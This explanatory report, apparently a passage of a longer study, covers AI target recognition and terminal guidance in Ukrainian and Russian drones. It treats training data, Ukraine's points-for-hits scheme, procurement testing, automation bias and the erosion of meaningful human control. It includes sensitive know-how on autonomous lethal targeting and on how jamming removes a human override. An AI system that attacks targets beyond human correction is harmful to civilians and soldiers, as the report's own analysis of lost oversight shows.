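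People then have to label what the footage shows. In 2022 a group of volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, labelled pictures from fixed cameras along main roads. CSIS reports that these pictures, and the models trained on them, became much less useful once Russian forces left northern Ukraine and their columns no longer drove past the cameras. The team started again with drone video, in which the same tank can appear at many sizes and angles. It wrote common labelling rules, covering factors such as resolution and season, and volunteers and private companies did much of the work.

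The collection has since grown to 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At 30 frames a second, that would be only 46 hours of continuous video, compared with the 2 million hours of footage. Labelling every frame would be wasteful because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but the size of the gap suggests that labels are much scarcer than footage in Ukraine.

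Developers train a model on the part of the collection that suits their drone, then test it on separate pictures, because a model can score well on its training pictures by memorising them. The Avengers team's test set includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, and the team checks for false alarms as well as missed targets. The new version then goes to the front. When the enemy finds a way to fool it, developers collect examples of the failure and train the model again.

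The best evidence of how quickly combat data can improve software comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates all the stations remotely. Updates to attack drones are probably slower, because many are in crates at the front and have no permanent network connection.

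### Why the models are small

A model on a drone has to run on a cheap chip and process 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. A large general model needs far more computing power than such a chip has, so Ukrainian companies train small models for a particular camera, flying height or set of targets. The Avengers team found that several specialised models recognised objects in drone footage more accurately than one comprehensive model. Specialised models also take less time to retrain.

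Most companies take open-source software and published vision models, largely from civilian research, and train them further on military examples. This keeps development costs low, which matters for a drone that flies only once. Russian engineers can download the same tools, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their finished software. CSIS says an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software.

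Small models are less reliable on rare cases. If ambulances appeared in one labelled frame in 10,000, the full collection would contain 500 such frames, but a set of 20,000 frames selected for one camera and height would contain about two. A model trained on that set would learn almost nothing about ambulances. A test set chosen the same way would hardly reveal the problem unless somebody had deliberately added more ambulances.

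A model can also fail when a crew uses it from a greater height or after the first snow. Its confidence score may not drop when this happens, as the American missile-recognition test showed, so the crew may not notice the failure. CSIS cautions that the "black-box nature" of these models makes outcomes unpredictable in combat, and considers full autonomy high-risk unless operators can understand how the software reaches its decisions.

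One Ukrainian company trained its software on openly available pictures to recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, artillery and infantry. A separate category for civilian cars should make the software less likely to label them as military vehicles. But soldiers also drive civilian cars, and CSIS lists civilian cars among the software's "target types", so a crew could use the same category to attack those cars.

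### Points for confirmed hits

Under a Ukrainian scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a military unit submits video of a strike, earns points if officials confirm it, and spends the points on drones and other equipment. Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, designed the scheme and runs Brave1 Market, the online shop where units spend their points.

Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), which reprints a Washington Post report. In BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, a member of the checking team said it analysed thousands of hits a day and scored "hit" and "destroyed" differently. By spring 2026 nearly 95 per cent of units that operate drones had joined the scheme, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were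 supplied* (2026). The ministry says the confirmed strikes form a dataset in DELTA that also helps train AI models.

The government changes the point values when it wants units to attack different targets. In August 2025 a tank was worth 8 points and a drone pilot 25, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. That September the ministry doubled the points for soldiers, to 12 for an infantryman, because Russia was attacking with small groups of infantry. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, describes two later changes. Since April 2026 a Russian drone operator has been worth twice as much as an infantryman. On 4 December the ministry announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered drone as for a propeller-driven Shahed.

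These changes probably affect the software too. If infantry are worth more, crews will look for and film more infantry, and developers will have more examples of them to train the next model.

### Faster buying and separate modules

The first unit to order drones with points through Brave1 Market received them in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. At that time, the shop offered more than 150 models. By November 2026 it had 1,800 items, and those in stock arrived in about eight days (Mukhina, 2026, *What do front-line units pick most*). Units order these items in addition to the equipment they receive from central supply.

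Laichter reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the first year, and that more than 400 units received about 500,000 drones, ground robots and other systems. Mukhina reports total orders of more than $2 billion three months later. Orders may have risen sharply, or the larger figure may include equipment that units bought with money.

Many companies sell recognition and guidance software as separate modules, so a drone manufacturer can replace a module without redesigning the aircraft. In August 2026 the shop listed 46 products that use AI, including separate modules for target recognition and terminal guidance, according to the Ukrainian news site ForUA. However, one company told CSIS that it needs between several weeks and a month to fit a module to a new type of drone.

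The shop gives developers quick feedback, because a unit that dislikes one module can order another the following week. But soldiers judge a product by their own experience, which can mislead them. In 2024, many lost interest in AI guidance after setting up cheap kits badly.

### Access for companies and allies

A private company would struggle to collect millions of labelled battlefield pictures by itself, so the defence ministry lets approved companies train models on its collection through a platform called Avengers Labs. A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height, and it trains its model inside the ministry's protected system. The ministry's listed conditions are about security. A company's owners and managers must have no Russian ties, and the company must not be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory.

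A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026 with technology from the American company Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). The Dataroom provides ordinary and thermal images of aircraft in different weather and at different times of day, mainly for developers of interceptor drones.

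Britain became the first foreign country to get access to Avengers Labs, under an agreement signed on 24 August 2026. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for drones that must work without communications or satellite navigation. Ukraine removes identifying details from the data, releases it after a delay, and doesn't let the companies download it.

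The delay protects soldiers who are still fighting, but makes the data less useful. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence companies, said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that Ukraine's advantage over Western developers lay in "the constant updating of data and imaging". A British company working with older pictures may not see the newest Russian camouflage until after Ukrainian companies have retrained their models.

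Some footage also reaches allies through a dataset available to NATO and Ukrainian users. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that it contains more than 500,000 hours of drone video. The American company Enabled Intelligence is responsible for the dataset, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

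### The Russian counterpart

Less is known about how Russia collects data and updates its software, because most of the public evidence comes from drones that Ukraine has captured or shot down. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first Russian modules for target recognition and terminal guidance to between 2022 and 2024. The first confirmed Shahed with a camera, an AI module and radio control dates from 19 June 2025. In 2026, Russia introduced the Geran-4, which has machine vision.

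The Institute for the Study of War described another Russian drone, the Tyuvik, which its developers say can attack without a pilot once operators choose the target. Russian specialists said it navigates with stored maps and image recognition.

Russia has been steadily releasing new designs, but it may have less data to train their software on. David Hambling, a writer on drones, told Forces News that Russia had nothing like Ukraine's vast cloud storage, though this is an outsider's assessment. Russia can partly compensate by testing prototypes in combat, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. But such tests can also help Ukraine, as the unencrypted software in those drones did.

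### How far the software has spread

Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million built that year. According to Axe, AI came into wide use on FPV drones in 2025 and on middle-strike drones in spring 2026.

Total production also grew quickly. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to CSIS, and 3 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). Molloy's figure of 4.5 million a year may refer to factory capacity. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that by October 2026 the defence ministry's procurement agency had contracted for four times as many drones as in the whole of 2025.

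The ministry approved 650 drone systems for use between January and late September 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Сили оборони отримали 650 нових безпілотних авіаційних комплексів з початку року* (2026). CSIS counted 140 approvals in the first nine months of 2024. Many of these systems have no AI, but the increase shows how much faster new designs now reach the army.

The latest totals for AI are less precise. In August 2026 the ministry said its forces were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, and that over 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones (UNN, *Понад 70 систем зі штучним інтелектом допомагають Силам оборони вражати цілі*, 2026). In September it said hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It didn't give the number of hits, so the increase could have started from a few hundred a month or from a much higher base.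 The ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision and AI, but these figures don't show what share already have them.

### Training in a day

More soldiers can use these drones because the autonomous functions are quick to learn. A Ukrainian military instructor told CSIS that training that once required many flying hours now takes hours or even minutes. The study gives a range of 30 minutes to a day. One company watches where new pilots struggle with its targeting system, changes the system accordingly, and works with drone schools to include it in their courses.

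The basic FPV course that Jajcay described took about five weeks. A soldier can learn to mark a target and hand over control in half an hour, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because someone still has to fly the drone to within sight of the target. Drones that also navigate by themselves will save the most training time.

### What the strike records leave out

The points scheme rewards confirmed hits on Russian soldiers and equipment, so crews have a good reason to submit video of a burning tank but no similar reason to submit video of a burning civilian van or Ukrainian truck. If developers judge their software by confirmed hits alone, they may choose a version that kills more civilians.

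The two settings of the hypothetical recognition software in the previous section show how this could happen. Both search roads with 100 military and 5,000 civilian vehicles. Suppose that drones attack everything the software flags, that every attack hits, and that crews report only the military vehicles:

| Setting | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Hits that crews report |
|---|---|---|---|
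| Loose | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Strict | 70 | 10 | 70 |

The loose setting looks better in the strike records, although it hits ten times as many civilian vehicles. A pilot who checks each target would prevent many of these mistakes, so the danger increases as software takes over more of the targeting decision.

The ministry's figures are similarly one-sided. It says its detection system in DELTA processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. It doesn't say how often the system flags something that is not a target, or how it counts the targets the system missed, which is difficult if human analysts missed them too.

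The data also has a gap when a drone loses its link before impact, because the drone can't send video of its last seconds. Only another drone can then film what it hit, and there may be none nearby far behind the front. The records are therefore likely to be least complete for the flights on which software has the most control.

Several parts of the system help reduce these gaps. Officials check the claims, so a crew can't easily pass off a wrecked van as a tank. DELTA receives continuous video from reconnaissance drones as well as the clips that crews choose to submit, and some of that footage must show civilian vehicles and failed attacks. The Avengers test set measures false alarms directly if it contains enough civilian vehicles. All this could help developers find mistakes, but only if somebody looks for them and labels them. The software that ranks live video for DELTA's analysts prioritizes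 fighting and troop movements, so quiet roads get less attention.

Even a complete recording can be mislabeled. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes two videos that Ukraine's Spartan Brigade submitted for points in April 2026. In the first, a Russian soldier notices the drone at the last moment, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. In the second, he is lying motionless in a field. He may have been trying to surrender, or he may have panicked and tried to escape. The newspaper could not independently verify the videos. If a database lists the strike only as an infantryman killed, a developer who uses it will treat the strike as a success and will not see from the label that it might need legal review.

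The scheme does give crews a reason to spare soldiers who surrender. The official who spoke to the BBC said that capturing a Russian earned ten times as many points as killing one. But a crew gets those points only if it can bring the prisoner back to Ukrainian lines, which is much harder than hitting him.

The Ukrainian ministry's published totals don't include wrongful strikes, rejected claims or attacks on friendly forces, so outsiders can't tell whether such mistakes, including strikes on civilians, are becoming more or less common as the software changes.

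### Testing before purchase

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 announced the results of their first large test of terminal guidance under common rules. InternetUA reports that each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot's help. Each of the seven manufacturers had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their drones for purchase.

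The test is a real advance on buying from demonstrations and advertisements. Its minimum lock-on distance was also one at which a Ukrainian manufacturer's FPV cameras had failed the year before. But three attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable a drone is. If its chance of a hit on each attempt is *p*, its chance of passing is:

*P(pass) = 3p² − 2p³*

A drone that hits half the time will pass half the time, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time will pass 78 per cent of the time. If all seven drones were equally good, they would need a hit rate of about 76 per cent to average six passes. This rate is within the 70 to 80 per cent that people in the industry had claimed to CSIS. But with a hit rate of only 60 per cent, they would still get six or more passes nearly a quarter of the time.

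The published conditions also don't mention civilian vehicles, decoys or friendly troops. This omission is reasonable for a drone whose pilot marks the target, but would be serious for one that selects its own. Rare mistakes take many more attempts to detect. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in 100 opportunities, testers would need about 300 opportunities in a row without such a mistake.

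American rules are stricter as written. The 2012 text of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo rigorous hardware and software checks, followed by realistic tests. The weapons must work as expected against an adversary who adapts, and designers must minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The Directive doesn't set a maximum error rate or a number of trials, so its strictness in practice depends on the officials who apply it.

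The Directive also requires further testing when developers change a weapon after its first operational tests, partly to confirm that the change has not damaged its safety features. Retraining is such a change, because a model that has learned to recognise a newly camouflaged tank may have become worse at recognising a bus. Developers who retrain every week would have to test every week. They could run each new version through a fixed set of labelled pictures in a few hours, and the Directive encourages automated tests of this kind. Flight tests against moving vehicles take much longer, and crews at the front would have to keep using the old version until they were finished.

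## How the human role in a strike changes

Testing matters most for a drone that nobody can correct after launch. How much a person can still correct depends on how the crew and the software divide the attack. In the five arrangements compared here, the last human decision can come from two seconds to 20 minutes before impact.

### Five ways to divide an attack

The times assume that the drone flies at 25 metres a second, or 90 kilometres an hour:

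*time to impact = distance still to fly ÷ speed*

A drone that locks on 300 metres from its target hits it 12 seconds later. From 1 kilometre it takes 40 seconds, and a programmed flight of 30 kilometres takes 20 minutes.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | Time from the last required decision to impact | Area the decision covers | Whether anyone can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flight | The target and every movement of the drone | About 2 seconds, because of video delay | What the camera shows | Yes, while the link holds |
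| Terminal guidance | One object | 12 seconds from 300 metres, 40 seconds from 1 kilometre | That object | Only while the link holds |
| Chosen site, machine-chosen aim point | The site and the types of object to hit | 20 minutes for a 30-kilometre flight | The site and its surroundings | Not without a link |
| Search area with permitted target classes | The area, the classes and a time limit | Flight time plus search time | Up to several square kilometres | Not without a link |
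| One person supervising many drones | Each target, or only an area for the group | A few seconds to many minutes | Several places at once | Only with a link and enough attention |

Even a pilot who flies by hand doesn't control the drone right up to impact. If the video is delayed by two seconds, the screen at the moment of impact shows the view from 50 metres away.

With terminal guidance, the software follows the marked vehicle if it moves, so the danger comes from whatever moves towards that vehicle. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 12 seconds and about 560 metres in 40. If the drone's camera covers 60 degrees, a bus that far from the target would have been near the edge of the picture when the pilot marked the target. From 1 kilometre, the bus would also have been only about a dozen pixels long.

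When planners choose a site and leave the aim point to software, as Russian operators reportedly did before the Zaporizhzhia strike, they make their decision before take-off. A fuel tank will still be there 20 minutes later, but different people will probably be standing near it.

A crew leaves more undecided when it gives a drone an area to search, as in the test near Chasiv Yar that a Ukrainian drone maker described. If a drone flies 5 kilometres to its area and may then search for ten minutes, the crew makes its last decision up to 13 minutes before impact. If the camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, the drone can search 3 square kilometres in those ten minutes. The crew has approved an attack on anything there that the software assigns to a permitted class, without having seen any of it.

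One person can supervise many drones under most of the other arrangements. The supervisor may mark every target or only draw an area on a map, which gives less control.

### An override that fails with the link

Supporters of supervised weapons often point to the operator's power to stop an attack. To use that power, the operator must see the problem, decide to intervene, and get a command to the drone in time.

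A drone might lock onto a truck from 300 metres away when the truck's portable jammer blocks the drone's link to its pilot within 250 metres. The drone crosses the first 50 metres in two seconds and flies the remaining ten seconds on its own. If the video is delayed by two seconds, the last picture to reach the pilot shows the moment of lock-on. The pilot nominally has an override but sees nothing after lock-on that could be a reason to use it.

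Locking on from 1 kilometre gives the pilot 30 seconds before the drone reaches the jammer, and 28 seconds of new video. But the pilot has to choose the target from a much poorer picture. A longer lock-on range therefore helps the pilot supervise the strike after choosing a target, but may make the choice worse.

The designers could program the drone to abandon the attack whenever it loses the link. That would restore the human veto, but it would also let the jammer protect the truck again, which armies buy terminal guidance to prevent. An army that wants the attack to continue without a link has to rely on what people decided before the link failed.

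Operators can also lose contact with their commanders. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran after mistaking it for a cruise missile. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach its superiors for permission because of jamming or heavy network traffic.

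### Less attention for each drone

If one person has to approve ten strikes a minute, they have six seconds for each decision. In that time they have to switch to the right video, work out what it shows, look for civilians and answer. If it takes two seconds to understand where the drone is and which way it faces, four seconds remain for the judgement.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is pushing units to run strikes with fewer operators. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns a whole raid to a single operator to save manpower. A developer with Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, told Euromaidan Press that one operator could control strikes on several targets at once, which could greatly reduce the number of operators an army needs.

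One operator can fly several drones at once only if each drone needs less than their full attention from launch to impact. The effect on human control depends on which part of the flight gets less attention, since nobody needs to make a moral judgement while a drone crosses an empty field.

Ukraine already uses a system that saves the operator's attention for the end of the flight, though it delivers supplies rather than carrying out strikes. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes how the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for a group of drones, which take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

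A bomber crew could work in the same way. Suppose the final stage takes two minutes and five bombers arrive two minutes apart. One pilot can then give each bomber full attention, and the raid takes ten minutes. If all five arrive together, each gets only 24 seconds of the pilot's attention. The crew still has a good reason to bring them in together, because air-defence gunners can shoot at the drones one at a time if they arrive separately.

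Another way to save staff is to centralise the choice of target but keep a crew for every drone. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one operator send targets to drone crews from a tablet in real time. Two people should then look at each target, but the crew may assume that the operator has checked it, while the operator assumes that the crew will.

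Too little work can be as harmful as too much. Bode and Watts cite research on air-defence crews whose job had been reduced to watching a screen. People struggle to stay alert for hours with nothing to do, and an internal American review identified this loss of vigilance as one cause of the accidents in Iraq in 2003.

### When crews trust the machine

The weapon in those accidents was the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its software classifies radar tracks as aircraft or various kinds of missile. In automatic mode, once the crew has set it to "ready", it can fire without further action from the crew, who can only veto. On 24 March 2003 a Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet that the software had classified as a missile. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F-18. Three airmen died in these two engagements, out of 11 by the system in that campaign.

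The British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, five times as long as a drone takes to reach its target after locking on at 300 metres. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The US Army had been so confident in automatic mode that it had reduced its crews' training and experience, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant made the decision to fire. The Army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified tracks and that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly in exercises, but it hadn't made these weaknesses clear to the crews. More time would have helped them little unless they also knew when to doubt the system.

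Psychologists call this tendency to over-rely on a machine automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice, is algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

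Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge seems to make them careful. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because much of the advice was correct. Participants also switched more often when the pictures were harder or when they had done badly in practice. Both conditions are likely at the front, where a newly trained pilot may be looking at a blurred image on a poor screen.

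### Better results from soldiers

In a later version of the experiment, people with military training followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers only the easier pictures, on which participants could check the advice themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

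Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rate was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public when the advice was wrong. Even at the cadets' rate, if software wrongly flagged 100 civilian vehicles, about eight would be attacked.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The count covers 516 trials, almost exactly the number in which cadets should have received AI advice on an easy picture, so it seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

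The cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a machine or a person. That is sensible if the description is true. A drone crew can adjust its trust like this only if somebody tells it how often the software is wrong, and the Patriot crews didn't get that information.

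An Israeli experiment found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real system that recommends targets. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. They may have been judging the evidence more carefully, or a detailed screen may make people more willing to approve a strike, which would be dangerous if the details were wrong.

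Work for the Australian Army Research Centre supports this. It tested people in realistic simulations instead of only asking them questions, and found that they may give a decision aid's data no weight.

### Why experiments may understate the problem

These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically obey a computer. They are weaker evidence about drone pilots, partly because participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. On a drone with recognition software, the square may appear before the pilot has noticed anything, as in the report by Martyshchenko, so the pilot has no initial judgment to defend.

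The advice in the experiments was also wrong much of the time, which may have made participants more wary of it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A pilot who has seen the software mark 50 real trucks in a row will probably check the next square less closely. As software improved and made fewer mistakes, people would then catch a smaller share of them.

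None of the experiments could reproduce fear, exhaustion or the death of a friend the day before, which could affect judgement in either direction. According to a comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the Israeli participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, a failure of restraint that has little to do with machines.

The best-known case from a real war, Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza, is disputed. Lavender is a decision-support system that suggested suspected fighters as targets. According to a passage of *Black Box Warfare* quoted in the same comments, it identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks, and reports suggested that many operators approved them in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of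 confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators may have followed their orders exactly, and retraining them would not have corrected a confidence threshold that their superiors had set too low.

### DELTA, Svod and the commander

Ukraine's DELTA and its Russian counterpart, Svod, create the same difficulty at headquarters. Russia tried Svod in late 2025 and has since been issuing it to front-line units. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, described how such systems work in an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post as *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026). A drone detects something and sends the information to software, which places it on a live map and notifies the nearest artillery unit. A decision-support system then gives the commander a set of options.

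Both armies say that this keeps a human in the loop. Miron said it was impossible to find out how far that was true, and added that "under time and pressure, commanders often do as AI suggests." This is her expert judgement, not backed by published figures, and the Israeli experiment suggests otherwise. But the experiment tested whether people accept or reject a proposed strike. A commander who picks one of three options has used judgement, but may never learn about a fourth that the software left out.

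In some ways the commander is better placed than a drone pilot to check a target. The commander can ask for another look, call the unit that reported the target or wait. A pilot whose drone is 12 seconds from a truck can't do any of that. But a mistake at headquarters can spread further, because every crew that receives the wrong target may attack it.

These systems may mainly affect the number of targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match the targeting performance of a 2003 cell with more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

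Shereshevsky considers this speed a deeper danger than automation bias. He compares a staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If the staff had 2,000 hours for checking, it could spend 20 hours on each of 100 targets, but less than seven minutes on each of 18,000. Even if every target is lawful, the army can now attack many that it would once have left alone for lack of time. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them, and he argues that much of the restraint in past wars existed because armies couldn't attack everything they were allowed to.

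He calls this argument theoretical, and it is unclear how well it fits Ukraine, where since 2022 both armies have wanted to hit more targets than they could. But cheap drones do remove another old limit, the shortage of weapons. With 1,000 drones, an army may not have to choose among 100 targets, as it would with ten missiles.

### Practice that becomes the norm

Human control can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Bode and Watts examined 28 air-defence systems and argue that decades of small changes turned their operators from controllers into supervisors. Engineers automated one task after another, and each software update looked reasonable by itself. The result was an unspoken idea of how little a person needs to do, which has spread widely because militaries in at least 89 countries operate such systems. Much of the practice was already in place while diplomats in Geneva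 were debating human control.

Written rules did little to prevent this. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile-defence systems like the Patriot may use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, said the Army met the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

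Drones in Ukraine have followed a similar path in about three years, from manual flight to terminal guidance to the tests in Crimea. Each step moved one more task to the software, and crews had good military reasons for each. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that these incentives will completely push aside human decisions about proportionate force and civilian safety.

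People still make the decisions partly because the software isn't good enough. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that during trials at the front, drones with AI often overlooked targets that a sharp-eyed pilot could see. He expected this to change with time. Merlin Hipp, whose German company works with Ukraine, thought his next model would be as good as the best pilots. If armies keep a person in the loop mainly because the person sees better, they will have less reason to do so as the software improves.

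But the Patriot's history also shows that an army can reverse a move toward autonomy. After the accidents of 2003, the Americans required Patriot crews to get specific permission from an air force authority before firing. Hawley said this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for anyone to ask. The army accepted that limitation after it had killed allied airmen and an American pilot, deaths it could not overlook. By contrast, an army that launches a drone without a video link may never find out if the drone kills a bus driver far behind the front.

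### The case that people still decide

The argument that people remain in control is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. In every arrangement in the table, people choose the mission and a target, site or area, and usually the types of object that the software may attack. They can often choose more carefully before the flight than a pilot can at the end of it. A long-range Ukrainian strike follows a detailed written plan, while a pilot under fire may have only seconds to choose.

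A delay between decision and impact isn't new, either. Gunners can't call back an artillery shell, which may be in the air for a minute or more, and a cruise missile can fly for an hour towards coordinates that a planner chose the day before. If 12 seconds without a veto made human control meaningless, few gunners would ever have had meaningful control over their fire.

Terminal guidance can bring the result closer to what the pilot wanted. An FPV drone that loses contact with its pilot 250 metres from a tank is still carrying explosives and will come down somewhere. Software that can hit the tank with an accuracy of about a metre carries out the pilot's decision better than a jammed radio link would. It also makes people in nearby houses safer, as long as the tracker doesn't switch to another object.

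Autonomy may also improve the conditions in which people decide whether to strike. Russian units hunt Ukrainian drone pilots, and software that lets a crew launch from farther away would reduce that danger. A pilot who is less worried about being attacked can spend longer studying the image.

People can make terrible mistakes that automation did not cause. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. A rule that always gives the final decision to a person, even one under such stress, would not have saved the passengers.

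The armies mostly say that people still pick the target. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russian drones increasingly pursue targets by themselves, but that an operator still has to determine what the target is. Ukrainian officials and soldiers have generally said the same of their own drones, and the defence ministry's cargo system returns control to a person for the last stage. Euromaidan Press' sources also said that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, were wary of letting software choose targets, particularly if a false alarm could kill their own troops. Commanders therefore have a practical reason to keep a person involved even where no law requires it.

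### What the accounts of control require

The accounts of meaningful human control support parts of both cases. Roff and Moyes count design, testing and training as forms of control, which supports the view that decisions have moved earlier. But they also require that a person can intervene in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon to respond to the relevant reasons, including reasons that arise after launch.

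Bode and Watts put most weight on the moment of use. In their view, operators must understand how the system chooses targets, where it fails, and what is happening around the target. They must also be able to question the machine's choice and abort the attack.

Terminal guidance against a lone tank comes close to meeting these standards. A pilot who has watched the tank for a minute understands the situation, and little is likely to change in 12 seconds. The crew might surrender in that time and the drone would not respond, but a shell would not either. Control is weaker at 1 kilometre, because the pilot sees less and more can happen in 40 seconds. It is weaker still if the pilot has only accepted a square that software drew around something too small to recognise.

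When software picks the aim point, much depends on the site. A planner may know almost everything that matters about an isolated ammunition depot 20 minutes in advance, but at a petrol station in a city, the planner knows that civilians will be there. An override would give a pilot the chance to spare them, but it would not make the station a better choice of target. Control in the philosophers' sense makes people answerable for how they use it, so whoever chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is answerable for that choice.

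The claim that control has only moved earlier is weakest when a drone is sent to search an area for targets. To make the whole decision before launch, a planner would need to know what will drive past during the search. This may be possible on a track behind the front that only army trucks use. On a road with 50 civilian vehicles for every military one, even fairly accurate software can be wrong about half the vehicles it flags as military, and the planner has no way of knowing which ones. The Red Cross's proposed limits on target type, duration and civilian presence would allow something close to the search on the track but rule out the one on the road.

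A person supervising many drones may approve every strike and still fail all of Bode and Watts' conditions if they have six seconds to decide, have not first formed their own opinion, and don't know the software's error rate. This arrangement appears to preserve the most human control because the person approving the strikes remains "in the loop".

Human control can move earlier without getting weaker, but only if the facts that would change the decision are already available at that point. They often are for a parked radar or a bunker. But someone deciding 13 minutes before impact, however carefully, can't know what the traffic and crowds will be like at impact, or whether anyone will have surrendered or an ambulance will have arrived.

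It is harder to judge how often each of these situations occurs. The armies' statements that people decide may be true, but Miron is right that outsiders can't check them. It would help to know how often operators reject a target that the software proposes, and how often they are right to, but neither army publishes such figures. For example, if software is wrong about one target in 20 and its operators reject one in 1,000, they aren't doing much checking.

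### How far this applies to other AI

Researchers have found the same weakness in civilian life. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare air-defence accidents with crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car under the driver's supervision, and with incidents in Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They argue that over-reliance can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors and that it erodes their ability to control an AI system. A driver who must suddenly take the wheel after an hour with nothing to do has much in common with a Patriot crew.

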